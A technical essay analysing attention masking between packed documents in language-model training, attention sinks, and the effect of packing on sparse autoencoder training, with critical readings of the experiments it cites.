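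Cross-document attention is less of a problem in collections of long documents at ordinary context lengths. In a simulation by Freeburg, only 11.2% of the 8,192-token windows cut from a collection of books crossed from one book into the next, so masking attention between books would change nothing in the other 88.8%.

Masking also saves more computation in longer windows. With 400-token documents, a 65,536-token window has 2.15 billion attention pairs without a mask and about 13 million with one, a more than 160-fold reduction. At 4,096 tokens, the reduction is about 10-fold. Attention also accounts for a larger share of the total computation in long windows, because it grows with the square of the length while most of the network's other computation grows in proportion to the length. Hugging Face found no benefit from the mask at ordinary lengths and says it adopted it mainly for speed on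 long sequences.

Skipping attention between documents saves less time in practice than in theory. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) describes further training of Llama 3 8B with 64K-token sequences on eight processors. Switching from full attention to a kernel that skips masked pairs raised the speed only from 2,770 to 2,780 tokens per second on each processor, because processors with short documents finished early and waited for those with long ones. The researchers then sorted the batches by the sum of the squared document lengths, a rough measure of attention computation, so that the processors worked on similar loads at the same time. This raised the speed to 3,095 tokens per second, 11.7% above full attention. The gain shrinks with more processors, because each one has fewer batches to sort in a training step.

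### A test with 64K-token sequences

*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* also reports the effect of the mask on quality. The researchers trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on another 5 billion tokens, with and without a mask between documents. They then tested both models on six kinds of long-context task:

| Task | Open attention | Masked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a value in a long list of keys and values | 97.4 | 96.0 | −1.4 |
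| Answering questions from many retrieved passages | 53.6 | 54.9 | +1.3 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 20.4 | 29.4 | +9.0 |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 76.6 | 73.9 | −2.7 |
| Answering questions about a book | 37.2 | 35.7 | −1.5 |
| Summarizing legal documents | 36.3 | 37.9 | +1.6 |
| Average | 53.6 | 54.6 | +1.0 |

The average on short-context tests also rose with the mask, from 64.9 to 65.5. The researchers concluded that masking improves both long-context and short-context performance, and used it in the rest of their work. Hugging Face later cited this conclusion to support its own choice to use masking.

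The whole gain in the long-context average comes from one task, ranking passages. Without that task, the average is slightly lower with the mask (59.7) than without it (60.2). The ranking score comes from a single dataset and is very sensitive to other training choices. In another experiment in the same paper, it rose from 18.2 to 29.4 when the researchers doubled one setting of the position encoding. Three of the six scores fell with the mask, including in-context learning, where Zhao and colleagues had found some of their largest gains.

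The data mixture may explain why the effect was small. The long part of the mixture contained only documents of at least 64K tokens, each of which filled a sequence by itself. The mask could therefore affect only the short part, in which fewer than 1% of documents were longer than 32K tokens. Both models trained on full-length contexts from the long documents, unlike the masked models of Zhu and colleagues.

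The choice of starting model may also have given masking an advantage, because Meta had already trained Llama 3 with attention confined to each document. The unmasked run therefore had only 5 billion tokens to adapt to unrelated text as well as longer sequences. A model pretrained without the mask might have lost less performance without it here. The experiment supports masking as a safe default for long-context training, especially since it is also faster, but doesn't show a broad improvement in quality.

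### Models that attend in both directions

The strongest claim for the mask comes from work on diffusion language models. Bie and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Ant Group, converted two existing models into diffusion models of 16 and 100 billion parameters. During training, a diffusion model learns to restore randomly hidden tokens using the visible tokens on both sides. Without the mask, a token can therefore attend to documents both before and after its own.

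In the earlier example of a 2,048-token sequence with four 512-token documents, attention in both directions doubles the number of token pairs that cross a document boundary, from 1.57 million to 3.15 million. The share of pairs that cross a boundary is 75% for every document, including the first. The model never processes a document alone, so it is not trained on the single documents it will receive in use.

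Hiding tokens makes this worse. If training hides 90% of the sequence, a 512-token document has about 51 visible tokens, while the three unrelated documents together have about 154. If the separators are hidden too, the model may be unable to distinguish the visible tokens of the document it is restoring from those of the others.

Bie and colleagues introduced attention in both directions gradually. They divided each sequence into blocks and let tokens attend in both directions only within their block. A block size of one token is equivalent to ordinary left-to-right training. They raised the block size to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, the whole sequence, and later reduced it to make the finished model faster. They applied the document mask throughout because they expected attention between unrelated texts to confuse the model and make training unstable.

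They also tried random-length training and weighting tokens differently in the loss. They found the document mask "more fundamental" than either and report that it consistently gave better results, but they publish no scores for this comparison. The finding agrees with the experiments by Krell and colleagues on BERT, which also attends in both directions.

*UltraLLaDA* (2025), which extends a diffusion model's context to 128K tokens, calls interference between documents a key challenge. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* packs up to 15 documents into each 2,048-token sequence for its code model, with attention in both directions within each document and none between documents. The case for masking attention between documents is stronger for diffusion models than for models that write from left to right.

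## How much attention goes to the unrelated document

Zhao and colleagues measured attention in the models they had trained and found that tokens gave about half of their attention to an unrelated document in the context. That figure probably overstates the distraction, because language models often give a large share of their attention to the first token of a sequence, whatever it is, and in this test the first token belonged to the unrelated document.

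### The distraction proportion

The test joins two randomly chosen documents from the validation data. The first is 256 tokens long, an end-of-document token follows it, and then the second document begins. Suppose the first is part of a court ruling and the second is a bread recipe. For one token of the recipe and one layer of the network, the calculation takes the attention weights on all visible tokens, averages them over the attention heads, and adds up those that fall on the ruling:

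D(l, p) = a(l, p, 1) + a(l, p, 2) + … + a(l, p, 256)

Here l is the layer, p is the position of a token in the recipe, and a(l, p, i) is that token's average attention weight on token i of the ruling. A token's weights add up to one, so D is the share of its attention that goes to the ruling. Zhao and colleagues call this the distraction proportion and average it over 4,096 examples.

The share fell as the second document went on, but averaged over all layers it was still 45% to 52% at around the 256th token. If the token at position p in the second document spread its attention evenly, the share would be 256/(256 + p), which is 94% at the 16th token, 80% at the 64th and 50% at the 256th. The models were therefore close to an even spread by the end of the test. An appendix repeats the test on Wikipedia and GitHub separately and describes the models as much better than even. Both can be true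 if the models were far below the even share early in the second document and near it later.

Among the models trained without a mask, the one trained with BM25 packing, which groups similar documents, tended to have the lowest distraction proportion. The randomly packed model was more distracted on code than on Wikipedia, which fits the large effect of packing on code perplexity. Doubling the unrelated document to 512 tokens raised the distraction proportion for all models.

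The masked model needed a different separator for a fair test. During its training, no later text could attend to an end-of-document token, so the token would be unfamiliar in the middle of visible text. Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a newline, and the masked model then had the lowest distraction proportion of the four. The newline puts the packed models at a disadvantage, because they had learned to use the end-of-document token as a signal. But in the appendix, the masked model has the lowest proportion with either separator, so the choice of separator does not explain its lead.

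### Why the first token attracts attention

An attention head's weights must add up to one even when nothing in the context is relevant to it, and trained models tend to put the weight on an attention sink, a token that contributes little to the result.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average over the sequence. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on sequences of random tokens, so the attention does not depend on the first token's meaning.

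To find out where attention sinks come from, the researchers trained models of about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens of packed documents, with a 2,048-token window. The sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and the final sink rate was 18%. When they replaced the first token of every training window with a random one, the rate rose to 27%. When they put the same fixed token in the second or third position of every window, the sink moved to that token.

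Another of their experiments shows that a sink need not carry any information. They gave each head an extra key that every token could attend to and fixed its value vector at zero, so attention to this key added nothing to the head's output. The sink moved completely to this key, with 73% of heads giving it more than 30% of their attention and none giving that much to the first token. The validation loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 for the ordinary model.

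The first token of an ordinary sequence has a similar, though weaker, property. In Llama 3 8B, its value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. It also has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its activations depend on that token alone. If the court ruling opens with "The", a recipe token that attends heavily to the first position gets no information from that position except that the sequence began with "The".

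Sinks may protect a model from unrelated text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that models use sinks to limit how much information tokens exchange, since repeated mixing across many layers would make all tokens' representations alike. They changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token, which serves as Gemma's sink. By this account, a sink inside an unrelated document reduces the attention that the document's other words receive.

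*BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process images and text, cites an analysis arguing that the attention sink carries global information that shapes the output, contrary to the view that sinks carry no useful information.

### How packing and masking change sinks

Barbero and colleagues also trained models that differed in how they separated packed documents. Each model had about 120 million parameters and a 2,048-token window, and was trained on 30 billion tokens. The training data for every model included end-of-document tokens. For some models, it also included a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), either before every document or only at the start of each window. When the BOS was only at the start of the window, every token in the window could attend to it, even with an intra-document mask. The researchers measured the sink rate and the loss on 100 validation sequences.

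| Mask in training | BOS in training | Test input starts with | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | None | End-of-document token | 65.1% | 2.69 |
| Causal | None | Text | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Causal | Start of window | BOS | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Causal | Start of window | Text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Intra-document | None | Text | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | Every document | BOS | 83.3% | 2.67 |
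| Intra-document | Every document | Text | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| Intra-document | Start of window | BOS | 90.6% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | Start of window | Text | 0.00% | 7.78 |

Sinks formed under every training arrangement, but their strength and location varied. A model trained with BOS always at the start of its window lost its sink when BOS was removed, and its perplexity rose from about 15 to about 1,900. A sink can therefore be essential to a model even if it carries no information about the text.

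Without a BOS token, the intra-document mask cut the sink rate from 65% to 28%. Context length may explain part of this drop, because the mask also gives a model shorter contexts. In other runs by Barbero and colleagues, models trained on 128-token windows had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as the window grew. In the comparable runs, the mask lowered the loss by 0.02 to 0.03, or 2% to 3% in perplexity, a smaller gain than Zhao and colleagues found.

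A mask may also create new sinks. In an experiment on Llama 2, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) blocked the tenth token from attending to anything before it, and that token became a sink. An intra-document mask does the same to the first token of every document, so each document in a masked sequence can have its own sink. The distraction test cannot use the mask, because it would force the share of attention going to the unrelated document to zero. Without the mask, only the first token of the unrelated document has nothing before it.

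Separators can also be sinks. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), Kim, Shin and Park replaced one token of a text with an end-of-document token. In models with ordinary attention, the inserted token became the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on its position. Halfway through the text, roughly where Zhao and colleagues put theirs, it received about 20% of the attention from later tokens. Position mattered less in this experiment than in *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), where a special token kept in a fixed position throughout pretraining took over as the sink only if it was within about 16 tokens of the start.

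An attention sink on the separator would complicate the distraction proportion. The published formula divides the visible tokens between the two documents but does not specify which side the separator is on, and an extra 20% of the attention on either side would change the result substantially. The separator also comes after the unrelated document and can attend to all of it, so unlike the first token, it could carry some of that document's content forward.

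### How much of the share could be sink

Zhao and colleagues do not report the first token's share separately, and their appendix on the distraction proportion does not discuss attention sinks. That sinks inflate their figure is therefore an inference from other models, but its possible size is easy to work out. Let s be the share of attention on the first token, and u the share of the remaining attention that goes to the rest of the unrelated document. Then

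D = s + (1 − s)u, so u = (D − s)/(1 − s)

The table takes D as 48%, near the middle of the reported range.

| Attention on the first token (s) | Share of the remaining attention on the unrelated document (u) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 48% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 46.7% | 2% |

All of these values of s are plausible. Kim, Shin and Park quote the last one from earlier work for a model with ordinary attention. In their own experiments, the first token received 13% of the attention in a text with no separator. Barbero and colleagues' unmasked models without BOS must have averaged at least 19.5%, since 65% of their heads gave the first token more than 30%. So the unrelated words may have received over a third of the attention that did not go to the sink, or almost none of it.

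Sinks would also help explain why the share stayed so high. If attention were spread evenly, the unrelated document's share would fall steadily as the second document grew. The weight on a sink need not fall, because it does not depend in the same way on how many other tokens there are.

The comparison between training conditions has the same weakness. The masked model's lower distraction proportion could mean that it attends less to unrelated words, or only that its sink is weaker, as in the experiments by Barbero and colleagues. The difference between BM25 packing and random packing is more reliable because those two models had the same mask and separators, although their sinks could still differ in strength.

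The uncorrected measure could be badly misleading for larger models. Barbero and colleagues found that 78% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B gave BOS more than 80% of their attention, compared with 46% of the heads in the 8B model. Those heads alone put at least 63% of the 405B model's average attention on BOS. If the distraction test counted BOS as part of the first document, Llama 3.1 405B would appear more distracted than any model that Zhao and colleagues trained, even though Meta pretrained the Llama 3 models with an intra-document mask.

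In principle, attention to irrelevant documents can be measured separately from attention to the sink. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) does this with models given 20 documents, 19 of them irrelevant. For packed text, excluding only the first token might not be enough. In models that Kim, Shin and Park trained with separators, an average of 2.6 other positions acted as sinks, and 58% of these were end-of-document tokens. A built-in sink does not solve the problem either. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token remained the dominant sink in some heads after the researchers added one.

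### Other measurements of attention across documents

An earlier study, *Focused Transformer* (2023), measured how a model divides its attention between the previous part of its own document and text from unrelated documents. With d documents available, the model's own document received about 1/d of the attention, as if the model could not tell them apart. The researchers attribute this to standard training, which does not teach a model to distinguish the keys of different documents. Deliberately exposing the model to unrelated documents during training mostly fixed the problem. Zhao and colleagues recommend the opposite remedy and acknowledge the disagreement.

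A model can learn to attend very little to earlier documents if its design makes that easy. Liu (2026), in *First Passage Attention*, trained a 110-million-parameter model in which a token can lower all later tokens' attention scores for everything before it. In packed windows of 2,048 tokens, attention to earlier documents ranged from 0.2% to 10% across the layers, compared with 42% if attention were spread evenly. Nine of the 144 heads specialized in separating documents, and one of them dropped nearly all attention to the previous document at that document's end-of-document token. Each document also had a start token, which may have served as an attention sink inside the current document. When Liu switched the mechanism off, attention to earlier documents rose to between 10% and 21%, but this does not show what an ordinary model would do, because the loss also rose from 2.8 to 7.8.

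### Separating attention from influence

Even a corrected distraction proportion would measure attention, not its effect. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two can change by different amounts. When they replaced the end-of-document token with a newline, the packed models' perplexity on the second document rose by 13.5% to 15.3%, but their distraction proportion rose by only 3.4% to 4.6%. For the masked model, both fell by less than 1%.

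Measuring direct attention can also miss influence that travels through other tokens. The first words of the recipe might take in information from the ruling in an early layer, and later words could get it from them without attending to the ruling. *Back to the Question* (2026) found a path of this kind in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Irrelevant images caused the model to get some questions wrong. Blocking attention to those images from the token that produces the answer fixed only 3% of the errors, while blocking it from the question's tokens fixed 57%.

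The closest test on text is in *Right Reset* (Vegeto, 2026), which presents a method for finding good places to divide a document. At each candidate boundary, the method deletes everything before it, runs the model again on the next 24 tokens, and measures how much their internal activations change. Vegeto then checked whether deletion had little effect on the model's predictions at the chosen boundaries. In Qwen3-4B, the effect was smaller there than at the other boundaries by 0.404 in KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Choosing boundaries where later tokens attended least to earlier text gave a difference of only 0.094. Attention predicted the effect of deletion less well than activation change in all six models tested, though the gap was inconclusive for Gemma 4 E4B. The activation measure had an advantage because it came from the same deletion as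 the outcome it was meant to predict.

Vegeto used passages from books and technical guides, not packed training documents. Deleting the text before the boundary is also an imperfect test of contamination, because it removes the attention sink too. In a model that depends on a fixed BOS token, doing so could ruin the predictions even if the unrelated document had no influence. Blocking attention to the document has a similar drawback, since softmax then shifts the freed weight to other tokens.

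Replacing the unrelated text would avoid both problems. An experimenter could swap the ruling for a news report of the same length and keep the first token, the separator and the recipe unchanged. Any change in the recipe's activations or predictions must then come from the content of the unrelated document, whether directly or through the separator or other tokens. An ideal model would show no change. Comparing both runs with a run on the recipe alone would show how much of the remaining effect comes merely from having another document in front.

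Researchers have measured the effect of irrelevant text in prompts, and *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) traces part of it to particular attention heads. But none of these studies runs the replacement test on packed documents with models that differ only in their training mask. Without that test, the distraction proportion shows that models attend to positions in an unrelated document, but not how much the document affects their predictions.

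## Sparse autoencoders trained on packed text

Packed text can also affect sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study finished models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active features, which people can then try to interpret. To train one, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record its activations. If they pack the text, the activations for one document may be affected by unrelated documents packed with it. This can distort what researchers conclude about the model, but it does not change what the model has learned, because the weights stay fixed.

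### Where packing enters

At each layer, a language model holds one vector for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B the vector has 4,096 numbers. A sparse autoencoder takes one such vector x and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f is much longer than x, for example 32,768 numbers, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each number in f is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes

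‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (penalty on active features)

so the autoencoder learns to rebuild x from few features. In the standard design, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the penalty is the sum of the feature values. In the JumpReLU design, σ also removes positive values below a learned threshold, and the penalty counts the active features.

To collect training data for the autoencoder, the pipeline runs sequences of text through the language model and records the vector at every position of one layer. It then shuffles the vectors in a large buffer and draws batches from it. If packing puts a bread recipe after a court ruling in the same sequence and no mask separates them, the vector for "flour" may contain information from the ruling. After the shuffle, the autoencoder gets that vector alone, with nothing to indicate which part came from the recipe. The pipeline can prevent this mixing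 only while it runs the language model, by using an intra-document mask or giving each document its own sequence.

### What published pipelines do

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Block* that autoencoder training took a flawed practice from pretraining. In this practice, which they call block training, documents are packed into equal blocks, typically of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Their examples are the training library SAELens and two large public collections of autoencoders, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, but these three differ more than this grouping suggests.

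SAELens is the best example of a library that trains sparse autoencoders on packed text. Its guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, includes an example that prepares a dataset for GPT-2 in sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence opens with a beginning-of-sequence token, and an end-of-document token separates the documents inside it, but the documents don't get their own start tokens. The guide's sections on datasets and context length mention no mask between documents. Users can change these example settings. The guide also lists ready-made datasets with sequences of 128 to 8,192 tokens, and longer sequences can hold more documents.

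In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models, using text like that in Gemma's pretraining data. They do not state whether a sequence could hold several documents. They discarded the activations of beginning, end and padding tokens, and the mention of padding suggests that at least some sequences were not fully packed. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, they put the usual chat markers around each pretraining document, as if a user had sent it. This format looks more like separate conversations than block training.

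In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 autoencoders on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using unpacked text. They cut each document to 1,024 tokens and gave it its own start token, with no unrelated document before it. They left the activations of start and end tokens out of training.

Some sparse autoencoders use block training, but not all do. Newer collections cover instruct models more fully, where Li and colleagues expect the most harm. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every autoencoder for a pretrained Gemma 3 model has a version fine-tuned for the instruct model.

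### The FAST experiments

Li and colleagues propose processing one conversation at a time, in the format that the instruct model uses for chats. They call this Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST). They compared three ways of training an autoencoder:

- Web-text blocks: 2,048-token blocks cut from the Pile, a public collection of mostly web text, books and code.
- Conversation blocks: 2,048-token blocks cut from a set of 4.76 million conversations.
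- FAST: the same conversations, each in its own sequence of up to 8,192 tokens.

They tested seven instruct models, three from the Llama family (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and four from Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 7 billion), at several layers of each. They trained each autoencoder on 40.96 million tokens. The table shows the main results, including some missing from the paper's summary. KL divergence here measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

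| Measure | Model | Web-text blocks | Conversation blocks | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient signal-to-noise ratio at the first step (higher is better) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Features rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 10.2% | 21.1% |
| log₂ error on special tokens (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 7B | 5.1985 | 1.5093 | 0.6468 |
| log₂ error on all tokens | Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0024 | 1.4749 | 1.3892 |
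| KL divergence × 10⁵ (lower is better) | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 8.19 | 2.59 |
| KL divergence × 10⁵ | Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7 | 26.3 | 43.8 |

Only the last two columns use the same data, so the evidence about packing comes from comparing them. FAST did better in five of the six rows, by very different amounts.

### A theorem that rests on its assumption

The paper's theoretical argument concerns the gradient g, the vector that determines how each training step changes the autoencoder's weights. The gradient varies from batch to batch, and its signal-to-noise ratio compares the squared length of its average with its variance:

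GSNR(g) = ‖E[g]‖² / Var(g)

Li and colleagues call the difference between the gradient from a packed sequence and the gradient from the same text alone ε. They assume that ε averages to about zero and is uncorrelated with the clean gradient. The variances then add up, and

GSNR(packed) ≈ ‖E[g_clean]‖² / (Var(g_clean) + Var(ε)) < GSNR(clean)

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Adding uncorrelated noise with an average of zero to any signal lowers its signal-to-noise ratio, whatever the source of the noise. The argument therefore depends on whether unrelated text acts like such noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if it does not, contamination may also shift the average gradient.

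Even pure noise in the activations can break the assumption, because the gradient is not a linear function of the activation. Take an autoencoder with one input number x, one feature and no threshold, so that x̂ = wvx. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the decoder weight w is

−2v(1 − wv)x²

If x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then x² has mean 1 and variance 2, and the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is 1/2. Adding independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance s² to x changes the mean of the squared input to 1 + s² and its variance to 2(1 + s²)². The ratio is still 1/2 because the noise raises the average gradient along with its spread. Real autoencoders are far more complicated, but the example shows that contaminated activations do not necessarily lower the ratio.

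The measurements do favor FAST. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio averages 0.41 with FAST and 0.24 with conversation blocks over the eleven readings between steps 0 and 100. On Qwen2.5 7B, the averages are 0.39 and 0.20. According to the paper's formula for training efficiency, which also assumes zero-mean noise, doubling the ratio would halve the number of training steps needed.

But these readings cover very little of the training. Training on 40.96 million tokens in batches of 128 takes 320,000 steps, and the learning rate was warming up until step 16,000. The autoencoder's weights had hardly changed by step 100, so a cleaner gradient at that point does not establish that the finished features are better.

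### What the headline error compares

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Li and colleagues highlight an error of 0.6468 for FAST against 5.1985 for "the baseline", the autoencoder trained on web-text blocks. Both figures are base-2 logarithms and cover only special tokens, which here means the markers that open and close a chat turn, plus the words "user" and "assistant".

Without the logarithm, the errors are 36.7 for web-text blocks, 2.85 for conversation blocks and 1.57 for FAST. Replacing web text with conversations accounts for 96% of the total drop, which is unsurprising because ordinary web text contains almost no chat markers. FAST's error is 45% lower than that of conversation blocks on special tokens, but only 6% lower on all tokens.

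Part of the 45% may also come from a difference in data. The paper presents the chat format as a step of FAST and does not make clear whether the conversation blocks had the same markers. If they did not, even this comparison would partly measure how often markers appeared in each autoencoder's training data.

Training data alone can greatly affect how well a sparse autoencoder represents a concept. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction related to refusal. An autoencoder trained on chat logs represents this direction better with one feature than an otherwise identical autoencoder trained on web text does with 32. Using chat data even matters more than using the chat model, since an autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on chat logs represents the direction better than one trained on the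 chat model's activations on web text. Training devotes an autoencoder's limited features to what is common in its data, and requests for harmful help are rare on the web.

The headline result comes from one layer of one model. Across all layers and model sizes, the paper's tables contain 40 pairs of standard autoencoders in which one was trained with FAST and the other on conversation blocks. The FAST autoencoder had lower error on special tokens in 37 pairs. On all tokens, it had lower error in 31 pairs, and the median improvement was about 2%. For Qwen2.5 3B, it had higher error on all tokens in five of the six pairs.

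The gain is larger for JumpReLU autoencoders. FAST had the lower error over all tokens in 34 of 40 pairs, with a median error about 2.5 times smaller. These results should be read with caution because reconstruction error means little without the number of active features. An autoencoder that uses thousands of features per token can copy its input almost perfectly without helping to explain it. Lieberum and colleagues therefore plot error against the number of active features. Li and colleagues instead fixed the strength of the sparsity penalty, and their error tables do not report this number.

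The JumpReLU autoencoders that Li and colleagues trained may not have been very sparse. At layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, the error with FAST was about 17,000 times smaller for JumpReLU than for the standard design. The KL divergences were also tiny, at 0.00008 for conversation blocks. He and colleagues found that inserting one of their own autoencoders into the instruct version of the same model raised its loss by 0.090, about a thousand times that figure. The layers and designs differ, but a gap this large is hard to explain if both autoencoders use similarly few features. The SAELens guidance is to train this version of JumpReLU on at least 2 billion tokens, about fifty times as many as Li and colleagues used, because the number of active features may not fall otherwise.

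### Error and behavior can disagree

An autoencoder with a smaller error on special tokens can still preserve the model's behavior less well. At layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B, the JumpReLU autoencoder trained with FAST had about 37 times less error on special tokens than the one trained on conversation blocks, but its KL divergence on those tokens was 51 times larger (0.0015 against 0.00003). For this model, FAST also had the worst KL divergence of the three methods on all tokens, as the table above shows. FAST had the best KL divergence on all tokens in the other 11 comparisons, and in the two for Qwen2.5 0.5B it improved on conversation blocks more than 300-fold.

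Li and colleagues also measured how much the model's loss changes when they insert the autoencoder. With FAST, the change was always between −0.51% and 0.37%. With conversation blocks, it was about 40% for Qwen2.5 3B and at most about 10% for the other models. The KL divergence for the same model and layer was only 0.004 to 0.005, which is hard to reconcile with a 40% rise in loss unless the two tests used different types of autoencoder. Overall, FAST did better on the tests of behavior, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the model and the measure.

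### The length control and the prefix test

Besides removing cross-document attention, FAST keeps each conversation whole. A conversation block usually starts partway through a conversation, so the model may process an answer without the question. FAST also changes the context length. A late token in a block can attend to as many as 2,047 earlier tokens, while a token in a short conversation has few to attend to.

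To control for length, Li and colleagues repeated FAST on Llama 3.1 8B with conversations cut off at 2,048 tokens. The KL divergence was 2.62 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2.59 × 10⁻⁵ with a limit of 8,192 tokens and 8.19 × 10⁻⁵ with conversation blocks. They conclude that the gain comes from respecting the boundaries between conversations.

The control rules out only one explanation, that FAST does better because of a few very long conversations. Lowering the limit changed little, since 96.6% of the conversations already had at most 2,048 tokens. The maximum length was now equal, but typical contexts were still shorter with FAST than with blocks. The test data also consisted of dialogues, presumably processed one at a time, so the autoencoders trained with FAST were tested on the format they were trained on. Zhao and colleagues' perplexity comparison has the same weakness.

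Length does affect reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues found that the error rises rapidly over the first few tokens of a sequence and, in the activations that pass from one layer to the next, keeps rising slowly before leveling off. When He and colleagues tested their autoencoders, trained on 1,024-token documents, on documents eight times as long, the error in the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55. The 12% increase is larger than FAST's median advantage on ordinary text with standard autoencoders, but much smaller than its best results.

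The prefix test comes closer to isolating the effect of unrelated text. Li and colleagues trained with FAST but put 512 random tokens from an unrelated corpus before each conversation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.28 at the first step and from 0.37 to 0.20 at step 100, about the level of block training. On Qwen2.5 7B, the drop varied more, from 0.43 to 0.40 at the first step, 0.50 to 0.22 at step 10, and 0.31 to 0.30 at step 50. The effect may be steadier on Llama because Meta used an intra-document mask in pretraining, so the model isn't used to attending to unrelated text.

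The paper treats this test as direct evidence that preserving conversations drives FAST's improvements. But the published results include only the signal-to-noise ratio, for two models over the first 100 steps. They omit reconstruction error, KL divergence and feature ratings, so they cannot show that unrelated text makes the features worse.

Even the lower ratio may have a cause other than the content of the prefix. The first token of a sequence is usually an attention sink with an unusually large activation, and in FAST it is often the same marker each time. Suppose these large, nearly identical activations dominate the gradient. If they make up a share p of the data and a batch holds n activations, the ratio is

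GSNR ≈ np / (1 − p)

With 500-token conversations and batches of 128, this gives 0.26. A 512-token prefix makes each sequence about twice as long, so first tokens become half as common and the ratio falls to 0.13, whatever the prefix is about. This calculation assumes that the training data includes the first tokens and the prefix, which the paper does not specify. Two results give some support to the idea of dominant tokens. Lieberum and colleagues left out the tokens that open a user's turn because their activations are much larger than those of other tokens. In the Llama 3.2 3B autoencoders by Li and colleagues, the strongest feature on the marker that opens a turn had an average peak value of 20 to 38, while the strongest features on the other special tokens stayed below 0.9.

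A better test would use an intra-document mask. Researchers could train one autoencoder on conversation blocks with open attention and another on the same blocks with the mask, then compare the two on all the measures. With the mask, a whole conversation in a block gets essentially the same activations as it would alone, so the difference between the two autoencoders would show the effect of unrelated text. Any remaining difference between the masked autoencoder and FAST would come mostly from cutting conversations.

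### Ratings of the features

GPT-4o's ratings are the best evidence that FAST yields more useful features. GPT-4o read the five contexts in which a feature was most active and rated how consistent they were. A score of 5 means a clear pattern without exceptions, 4 allows one or two exceptions, and 1 means no pattern. On Llama 3.2 3B, the share of features with a score of 4 or 5 was 21.1% with FAST, 10.2% with conversation blocks and 7.0% with web-text blocks. Switching from web text to conversations therefore added 3.2 points, and switching from blocks to whole conversations added another 10.9. For the headline error, the change of data had the larger effect. On Qwen2.5 3B, the share was 23.5% with FAST and under 11% with either kind of block.

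The ratings depend on a fine distinction. He et al. used the same five-point scale and checked some features by hand. They identified features with no pattern but did not try to separate scores of 2 to 5, because they found the boundaries hard to draw. A language model that applies the same standard to every feature can still detect a real difference between methods, but whether 21% or 40% of the features count as good depends on where it sets the boundaries between scores.

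The ratings also do not show why a feature scores better. It may be because no unrelated text came before the conversation in training, or because the conversation was complete. Both are reasons to prefer FAST, but only the first concerns contamination.

A researcher who works on conversations can keep them separate without waiting for the answer. Doing so is at least as good on most measures, and it matches the way people use an instruct model. In the four timing comparisons by Li and colleagues, FAST, which keeps conversations separate, took 15% to 21% less time than training on web-text blocks.

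### What contamination would look like

None of these experiments identifies a particular contaminated feature, so any description of one is an inference. An autoencoder learns directions that recur across many activations, so it is unlikely to learn a feature for a specific pairing, such as a bread recipe after a court ruling, unless the pipeline repeats that pair. It is more likely to learn general effects of packing, which recur all the time. One feature might activate whenever another document came earlier in the sequence, and another might activate on the first words after a separator. Neither would be much use for studying a chat that starts a new sequence.

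A feature with a sensible meaning could also be active in the wrong place. Suppose a feature represents legal language, and the activation for "flour" in a recipe still carries some information from the court ruling earlier in the context. The feature may then be active on "flour". Researchers usually inspect a short excerpt around the most active token. If the excerpt leaves out the ruling, they find a legal feature active in a recipe for no visible reason, and with enough such examples they would give the feature a low rating.

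A low rating does not prove contamination. About 10% of the features He and colleagues checked by hand had no discernible pattern, even though each training sequence held a single document.

A researcher can test a feature directly by running the replacement test from the previous section and recording the feature's value at each token of the recipe. If replacing the ruling changes the value, the feature responds to the earlier document. If the feature is active in packed sequences but almost never when the same documents are processed separately, the autoencoder has used part of its capacity to represent the training format.

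### Checking a published autoencoder

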